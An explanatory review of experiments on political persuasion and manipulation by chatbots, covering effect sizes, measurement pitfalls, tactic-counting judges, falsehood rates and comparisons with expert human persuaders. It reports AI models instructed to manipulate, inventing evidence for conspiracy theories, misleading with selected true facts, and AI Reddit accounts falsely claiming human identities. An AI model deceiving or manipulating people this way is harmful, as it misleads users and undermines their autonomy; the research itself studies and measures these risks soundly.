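The same model can be more or less persuasive depending on how its developer trained it and what a user tells it to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants exchanged two to ten messages with a model, and most comparisons were with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants in one experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate effect, which makes the estimate of a third from the US election more believable.

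Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

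The researchers also tried their own post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models they tested. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Still, the Llama result is a problem for a law that ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, since a group with little money could make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one.

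Models also moved people further when told to use facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when told only to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points). Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values did worse than those told only to persuade. Personalisation, which meant giving a model information about the participant or training it on such information, added only 0.4 points on average.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to Americans. Its interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one either. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. So the evidence against a large benefit from personalisation is more consistent than the evidence for a benefit from conversation.

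Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, seemed to explain much of the variation in persuasion between versions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made models use more claims often made them less accurate. A search-enabled model rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when GPT-4o was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. These ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims.

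The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a rather weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

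Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The average across everything they tested was 9.4 points. One could quote any of these figures as the persuasiveness of AI.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The later experiment, from November 2025, measured the percentage-point difference in the share of people who took the chatbot's side between those it tried to persuade and those who had no persuasive conversation.

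| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

GPT-5 did best of the models when simply told to persuade, but worst when told to use information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall average at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The standard errors on these averages were between about 3 and 5 points, so the gaps between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. The models came in the same order on both issues, which gives the ranking some support.

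All four models were much more persuasive when they argued for the policies, which was the more liberal side. But each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so only people who opposed the policies heard the case for them. Those people may have been easier to persuade than supporters, so the result doesn't show that the models were better at arguing the liberal side.

Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues but found no overall gain in persuasion. In their transcripts, explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change, while suggestions such as signing a petition had a strong one. The attitude change may have come first, since a chatbot may suggest a petition once the person is already starting to agree. The two studies also used different models and numbers of issues. The safest conclusion is that facts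 made many models from 2024 and early 2025 more persuasive, and researchers should test whether this holds for each new model.

### What distorts the figures

Most participants in these studies came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A referee for the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), objected in the published peer review that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Lin and colleagues did find larger effects among Canadians who trusted AI more, though only in an exploratory analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but on average they continued for seven. That suggests they were interested, but they had already set aside time for a survey. Only field evidence can show how many people would hold such a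 conversation unpaid.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Nature Asia (2025) reported that people in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write that in the American experiment they told participants the AI was neutral and the study was about how people and AI interact, and revealed the instructions to persuade only afterwards. Participants could still have worked out from the first reply which candidate the AI supported.

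Comparing two groups does not remove this problem, because people who want to be helpful will move towards whichever side their chatbot takes. But one result suggests that this is not the main explanation for the gap between the groups. When the researchers told the models not to use facts, the gap fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. People who only wanted to please the researchers should have moved about as far with or without facts, unless the vaguer arguments also hid the purpose of the study.

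The choice of issue can raise or lower the effect. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten policies with moderate public support, so opinion could move in either direction. Lin and colleagues let participants choose the issue that mattered most to them. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out that people may hold their firmest opinions on such issues. That would make the effect look smaller than for an issue few people had thought about.

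The size of an effect also depends on the control group. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the lower tuition fees by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. A campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points, so the chatbots' advantage over the campaign was 6.8 points. That comparison still favours the chatbots, because reading and answering about seven messages takes longer than watching a short video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses a different comparison, measuring AI's effect against that of skilled human persuaders.

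Some researchers report how many people changed sides instead of how far the average moved. If 20 people in a group of 100 move from 45 to 55 on a 0-to-100 scale and nobody else changes, the average rises by 2 points, but the share above the midpoint rises by 20 percentage points. If all 100 move from 10 to 25, the average rises by 15 points and nobody changes sides. Campaigners may care more about the number who change sides, but that number depends heavily on how many people start near the middle.

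Chen and colleagues asked for answers on a five-point scale, then counted each answer as support or no support. Their figure of 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't be read as twice the average of 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the two numbers measure different things. The choice of measure can even change how models rank. In the August experiment on the minimum wage, Grok 4 beat GPT-4.1 when the researchers counted supporters, but came last when they used the full scale.

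A referee asked Lin and colleagues for a similar count, arguing that a move from 100 to 98 may mean little. Their data on voting intentions partly answer this concern. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney model were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for his party than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre model, so the conversations did more than make committed supporters less enthusiastic. The size of the effect still depended on how the question was worded. In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki model raised his support, compared with the rival model, by 6.3 percentage points when the question was about the first round and by 13.3 when it was about a run-off between the two candidates.

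### How many people an experiment needs

Detecting a small effect takes many participants because people's opinions vary so much. Researchers express an effect as d, its size divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 7.5 points has a d of 0.3.

Suppose each group contains n people. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. By the usual 5% test, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it by bad luck. For 80% of them to detect it, a target that statisticians call 80% power, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. So d must equal 2.8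 × √(2/n), which gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

An effect of d = 0.3 therefore needs about 174 people in each group. An effect of d = 0.03, or 0.75 points on the same scale, needs about 17,400 in each group, because an effect ten times smaller requires a sample a hundred times larger.

Adjusting for people's starting ratings can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. In the American election experiment, the ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 42 points because many people were close to one end of the scale. The effect of 2.9 points was therefore about d = 0.07, which requires about 3,200 people per group according to the formula. Lin and colleagues had about 1,150 per group. But their regression explained 94% of the variation in the final ratings, mainly because it included the starting rating. Only the remaining 6% counts as noise, so about 200 people per group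 would have been enough.

Lasting effects are harder to measure than immediate ones. If a third of an effect remains at follow-up, the experiment needs nine times as many participants to detect it as to detect the original effect, and some participants will have dropped out. Lin and colleagues simulated scenarios in which some of the effect always remained. A simple comparison of the groups at follow-up found a significant effect in only 41% of them, while a method based on individual changes found one in 85%, which is why they preferred it.

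Differences between versions of a chatbot are usually smaller than the effect of talking to one at all. With a standard deviation of 25 points and no starting ratings, detecting the 0.4 points that personalisation added in the British study would take about 53,000 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure such a small difference because they had starting ratings and combined results from tens of thousands of conversations. Smaller studies that find no significant difference may have missed a real one. In the Polish experiment, the effect was 1.6 points smaller when the model did not personalise its arguments, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. That range is wide enough that personalisation may have contributed nothing or accounted for more than half of the 9.9-point gap.

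## How manipulative behaviour in a model is measured

Changes in people's ratings of support for a policy do not show whether a chatbot manipulated them. A ten-point rise in support for a ban on wood-burning stoves could result from accurate figures or from an invented study. The ratings would also not change if a chatbot invented a study but convinced nobody, so they cannot detect failed attempts at manipulation.

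Researchers measure manipulative behaviour by examining what the model wrote. They count manipulative tactics, check how many of its claims are false, or look at what it concealed, such as its purpose or the fact that it is a machine. These are measures of propensity, which is how often a model behaves in a certain way under given instructions. Efficacy is how much the model changes what people believe or do, and measuring it takes expensive experiments with people. The evidence so far suggests that propensity and efficacy often don't rise and fall together, and that developers therefore can't rely on counting tactics in place of those experiments.

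### Counting tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to a model.

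The researchers looked for eight tactics, chosen with advice from outside experts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the information around them. A second language model read every reply in the public policy experiments and marked any of these tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal.

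These percentages are shares of replies, and each conversation had at least five replies. If tactics were spread randomly across replies, the probability that a five-reply conversation contained at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵, or about 37%, for the model that was not told to manipulate, and about 84% for the other model. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both probabilities.

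These measurements depend on the judge's accuracy. On a set of clear examples labelled by experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. The researchers then tested it on harder material, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and compared its answers with those of two human raters. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, and the raters saw the tactic in only about 70% of the replies it flagged. The judge should do better on ordinary conversations, which contain more easy cases than this set did.

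Experts who labelled a small part of the harder set agreed with the judge more than with the lay raters, which Akbulut and colleagues take as a sign that the judge applies a fairly stable definition of the tactics. But agreement was poor in both cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.15 between experts and judge and −0.046 between experts and lay raters. People seem to disagree about where a tactic begins. For example, a warning that facial recognition will lead to the arrest of innocent people is a relevant fact unless it exaggerates the danger, which would make it an appeal to fear. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number alone, because the same judge marked both sets of replies and probably made similar mistakes in each.

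### Whether the tactics work

The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other model, but in public policy it was hardly more effective. Among people who started out neutral or on the model's side, 56% moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale with this model, compared with 55% with the model that had only a hidden goal and 47% with the cards. Among people who started out opposed, about 49% changed sides with the model told to manipulate, 46% with the other model and 31% with the cards. The two models also did not differ significantly in how many people signed a petition or gave up part of their bonus for a campaign group the researchers had invented. However, each condition had only about 500 people who started out opposed, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

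A test that only counts manipulative tactics doesn't measure whether they work. Suppose a developer trained a model to use such tactics in 9% of its replies instead of 30%, but the model remained almost as effective at influencing people. The developer could report a large improvement, and anyone who thinks these tactics wrong people whether or not they work would agree. But the change would do very little to reassure someone worried about the outcome of a referendum. A test that only measured efficacy would have the opposite fault, because it would score the two models as nearly equal despite the drop in manipulative tactics.

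Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on outside information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. A model might also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The finding that more frequent manipulative tactics do not mean larger effects rests mainly on public policy, the only domain in which the researchers had validated the judge and counted tactics. In the other two domains, the instruction to manipulate sometimes made a difference. In health, participants chose between two fictitious supplements. Of those who had first preferred the supplement the model was not promoting, 55% switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, against 41% for the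 model with only a hidden goal. Across all three domains, the two models differed significantly in three of twelve comparisons. More frequent tactics might explain those differences, but the researchers did not count tactics outside public policy.

The table compares each model with the cards using odds ratios, which are the odds that a participant did something after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. The first number in each cell is for when the model was told to manipulate, and the second is for when it had only a hidden goal.

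| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved strongly towards the view they already leaned to | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked part of a bonus | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum (1,000 dollars, 1,000 pounds or 100,000 rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one. The model seems to have been far more effective there than in health, partly because the finance cards it was compared with were weak. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured fund, only 17% moved strongly further towards it after reading the cards, compared with 58% for the health cards. The model told to manipulate reached 49% in finance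 and 59% in health, so by this measure it moved a larger share of people in health, even though its odds ratio there was close to 1. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants found the health cards more convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its safeguards.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indians were more likely to take the actions on offer, even though fewer of them moved strongly towards the view they already leaned to. But these figures pool the people who talked to a model with those who read the cards, and each country had its own list of policies. They therefore do not show that AI manipulates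 Indians more or less easily than anyone else, but they are a good reason to repeat such tests in each country.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online study in which nobody can come to real harm does not closely resemble ordinary life. They tested only written conversations between one person and one model. They did not study voice or video, companionship or mental health, highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, or propagandists who use a model to write their material.

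### Counting falsehoods

A chatbot can cite an invented study without using any of the eight tactics, so some researchers also check the model's claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Language models split the model's replies into separate claims, checked them against the web and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers counted any claim that scored below 40 as false.

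When allowed to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's belief in the theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale by arguing for it, and lowered belief by 12.9 points by arguing against it. Removing the model's safeguards made very little difference. Arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average, but it produced very large changes more often. With the version that lacked safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The experiment did not include a group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such a group.

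The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of its claims, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, almost as much as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really try, and it often argued against the theory instead. Even when it did try, it raised belief by only 64% as much as before.

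The fourth experiment casts doubt on the conclusion one might draw from this one, that falsehoods are what persuade people and that counting them is a good test after all. It compared four of the most advanced models at the time, again allowing them to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
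| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Among the three models that usually followed instructions, those that made a smaller share of false claims had a larger persuasive effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model's share of false claims is not enough to determine how persuasive it is. GPT-5.2, by contrast, mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so its score reflects its compliance with the instruction, not how persuasive it would be if someone bypassed its safeguards.

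Models can also mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in the other conversations. A model could say, correctly, that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and leave the user to conclude that the trails behind passenger jets are a secret programme. A fact-checker would find no errors in that conversation. The instruction to be accurate therefore helps a good deal, but a model can still manipulate people by choosing which facts to present.

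A second conversation then rebutted the false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. Most people who have been misled cannot expect such an immediate and full correction. After Claude or Grok had promoted a theory, the share of participants who said they would post in favour of it rose by about 9 percentage points, which was just short of statistical significance. Across the models, conversations against the theory cut that share by about 24 points. These were only stated intentions; for ethical reasons, nobody actually posted anything.

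### What the model conceals

If manipulation is hidden influence, it matters whether people notice what a model is doing, and one way to find out is to ask them. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. In public policy, the average was 3.7 for the model with only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the one told to manipulate, although both had instructions to argue for one side. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated GPT-4o as about equally unbiased whichever side it took, even though the share of its claims that were false was five times as high when it promoted the theory. The consent form had warned these participants that some of the information might be inaccurate.

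A model can also conceal that it is a model. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and the moderators released the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used another language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them.

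In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. A language model has no job and no past, so such claims are false almost by definition. A fact-checker would still miss most of them, because nobody can look up whether an anonymous stranger is a trauma counsellor.

The other labels are less useful as signs of manipulation. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93% of the comments and references to outside sources in 75%, but people also do both in honest debate. They found that 44% of the comments used vivid cases to suggest that something was common, which is bad reasoning but also ordinary human behaviour. They argue that the accounts relied on outside sources and disagreement far more than human members of the forum do, but their figures for humans come from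 other studies rather than the same discussions. Their labelling of faulty reasoning matched two human annotators about 95% of the time, but they measured this on the same 400 examples they had used to improve the labelling instructions, so they treat it as an upper bound.

The comments also show little about how an ordinary assistant behaves. For each post, the Zurich researchers generated sixteen replies and had a model pick the best one, and they instructed at least some of the models to disregard ethics. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text, so they could not determine whether a false identity changed more minds than an honest comment would have.

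Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether people are harder to persuade when they know they are reading AI-written text, as they should be if the text persuades mainly by concealing its authorship. In their study, published in *PNAS Nexus*, labelling the authorship of AI-written messages about public policy did not reduce persuasion. Labels may still be worth having, since people can reasonably want to know who is addressing them, but a reader who knows that an AI wrote a message may still not know that it is one-sided or wrong.

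### Tests without people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically expose participants to the worst a model might do. Many tests therefore use no human participants. The simplest are static benchmarks, which give a model a fixed set of prompts and score its replies. DarkBench, for example, checks single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking.

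Such a benchmark costs little to run, so a developer can test every new version of a model and see whether flattery has become more common. Researchers can also tell from a single reply whether a model will attempt something at all. Costello and colleagues judged this from the model's first substantive reply, using an automated test that agrees with human coders 84% of the time, about as often as the coders agree with one another. However, one reply doesn't show how a model behaves in the tenth exchange with someone who keeps disagreeing, and no benchmark of this kind can measure whether the person would have given in.

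Simulated users solve the problem of length but create others. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to language models that played people with varying knowledge of the subject and resistance to advice. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 22.3% from the model given only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The model told to manipulate had the higher rate in both settings, so the simulation would have shown which instructions were worse, but it would have overstated how often real users meet the tactics. The researchers think the difference is probably due to how the simulated users behaved, but note that they could prompt the model more aggressively without people present.

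The simulation had one advantage over the main experiments, because it included a model whose only instruction was to help the user decide. This model used the tactics in 1.9% of its replies. Most of the 22.3% therefore seems to come from giving a model something to argue for, even if nobody tells it to manipulate.

Using a model as the target is a much riskier way to measure efficacy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives ten models success rates of 82.2% to 98.8% in a test of "attitude reversal" in which the targets were other language models. The test's name is also misleading, because any movement in the right direction, however small, counted as a success, and the target did not have to change sides. On average, GPT-5.2 moved its target about half as far as Gemini 3 Pro did, but it still succeeded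 82.6% of the time.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to the targets, which developers had trained to be agreeable. The researchers then trained two target models to hold their position, using records of how people with different personalities resist persuasion. The average shift fell by 62% for one target and 49% for the other, although the persuading models were unchanged. The scores therefore depend at least as much on how compliant the target is as on how persuasive the other model is.

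Even the ranking of the models changed between tests. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate in the attitude test and the highest (94.4%) in a second test, where models tried to manipulate another model's vote. The tests are still useful for measuring how easily one AI system could talk another into something. A company that lets an AI agent negotiate for it is vulnerable if that agent is easily persuaded.

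Tests that use models as targets are not a substitute for evidence about people. The first edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had placed most models in its middle risk zone because of their influence on humans. According to Liu and colleagues, the earlier experiment with people on nine controversial topics found that more capable models were more persuasive. In their own voting test, which used models as targets, GPT-5.2 came last.

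## Whether AI persuades better than people in conversation

Most of the experiments described so far compared a chatbot with an unrelated conversation, a video or a set of cards. They show that AI can persuade people, but not whether a human persuader would have done worse in the same ten minutes. Until 2025, experiments that compared AI with human persuaders had mixed results. In a larger series in 2026, AI was clearly more persuasive than experts, apparently because it can write much more in the same time.

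### Mixed results up to 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the experiments that had directly compared AI with human persuaders by May 2025. Of the 112 papers screened, seven qualified, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g) in AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, AI is half a point ahead, with a plausible range from 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead.

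This average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot, because results differed so much between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. In a regression that included the type of model, the format and the topic, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But the regression estimated six numbers from 12 data points. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise, a problem Hölbling and colleagues warn of.

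The human competition was often weak too. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that earlier researchers collected their human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, where the writing can be poor. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates. It won 51.2% and ranked sixth of 21 contestants. However, the raters judged who debated better, and a listener can admire a speech without changing their mind. In another experiment, GPT-4 had access to personal details such as its opponent's age and politics. It beat human persuaders in 64.4% of the debates with a clear result, according to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*.

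In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success so that they would try harder. Other participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

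When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), where there was less room to improve. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% on questions where a human tried to mislead the quiz taker, and to 55.1% where Claude did.

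Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each further question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude less often once they had seen through it, which meant remaining at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human partners in this way. Testing a chatbot in a single conversation may therefore overstate how well it could deceive someone who uses it often and can recognise its mistakes, though voters get far less feedback on political claims than quiz takers can get from their own general knowledge.

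In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform the humans from the first experiment overall, but it was better at getting people to choose wrong answers. So by 2025 it was reasonable to think that some models could beat motivated amateurs at some tasks, but nobody had shown that they could beat experts.

### The contests with experts

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with much better human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. A later revision is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

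The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

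| Human persuaders | Who they were | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 workers from Prolific | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

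The experts had financial incentives to persuade, and the debaters also had time to prepare. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies to argue for and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. The best four in each group, except the random laypeople, won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters also earned an average of £8.50 per conversation, with the amount depending on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

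World-class debaters were only about one point more persuasive than the selected laypeople, and the canvassers were no better than those laypeople. Perhaps a person can't do much more in a short typed conversation, or perhaps the format keeps canvassers from using the skills that help them on a doorstep. If the format held them back, AI's lead over the canvassers would be less impressive.

The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI. They made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual debaters were, covering 275 people in the first two experiments and counting twice those who took part in both. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, below the AI's average effect of 13.9. But a typical debater had fewer than 20 conversations, so the researchers used a statistical model that pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their group, which could hide an exceptional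 persuader. The data are therefore strong evidence that few people can persuade better than the AI, but weaker evidence that nobody can.

AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among participants who started out relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who started out relatively favourable, who had less room to move up the scale. In the first two experiments, more participants dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI. That could bias the comparison, but AI was still more persuasive when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the participants who had left.

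### Donations to charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI also persuaded people better when the goal was to get them to donate their own money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

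In the June version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The researchers describe AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the difference of 10.8 pence, because the confidence interval for the canvassers ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. If the canvassers' true effect was near the top of that range, AI was well under twice as effective, and if it was near zero, the ratio means very little.

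The sums were also small. The canvassers' earlier donors had given about £36 each on average, and someone who gives away an unexpected 50 pence may still refuse a monthly payment. For this reason, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the paper substantially overstates its donation result. The experiment does show that AI's lead extended beyond rating-scale answers to donations.

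### Holding AI to human speed

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between AI and the debaters. They invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool. These 43 could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point.

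The debaters learned to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI in the same experiment each time. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses AI's average over all three experiments.)

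The researchers then slowed the AI down. In the first experiment, debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The constrained version waited an average of 92 seconds and aimed for 51 words. Because models are bad at keeping to a word limit, the researchers changed the limit every day to correct for earlier overshoots and undershoots:

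new limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the target average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its new limit would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The lengths therefore matched on average, but individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The unconstrained AI did 4.2 points better than the constrained one. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, this difference is good evidence that length and speed together caused AI's lead over the debaters, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

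### What the number of claims explains

Longer replies might persuade because they contain more facts, look impressive, or leave room to answer every objection. Hackenburg and colleagues think facts are the main reason. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12. People rated the constrained version lower, especially on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, which each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

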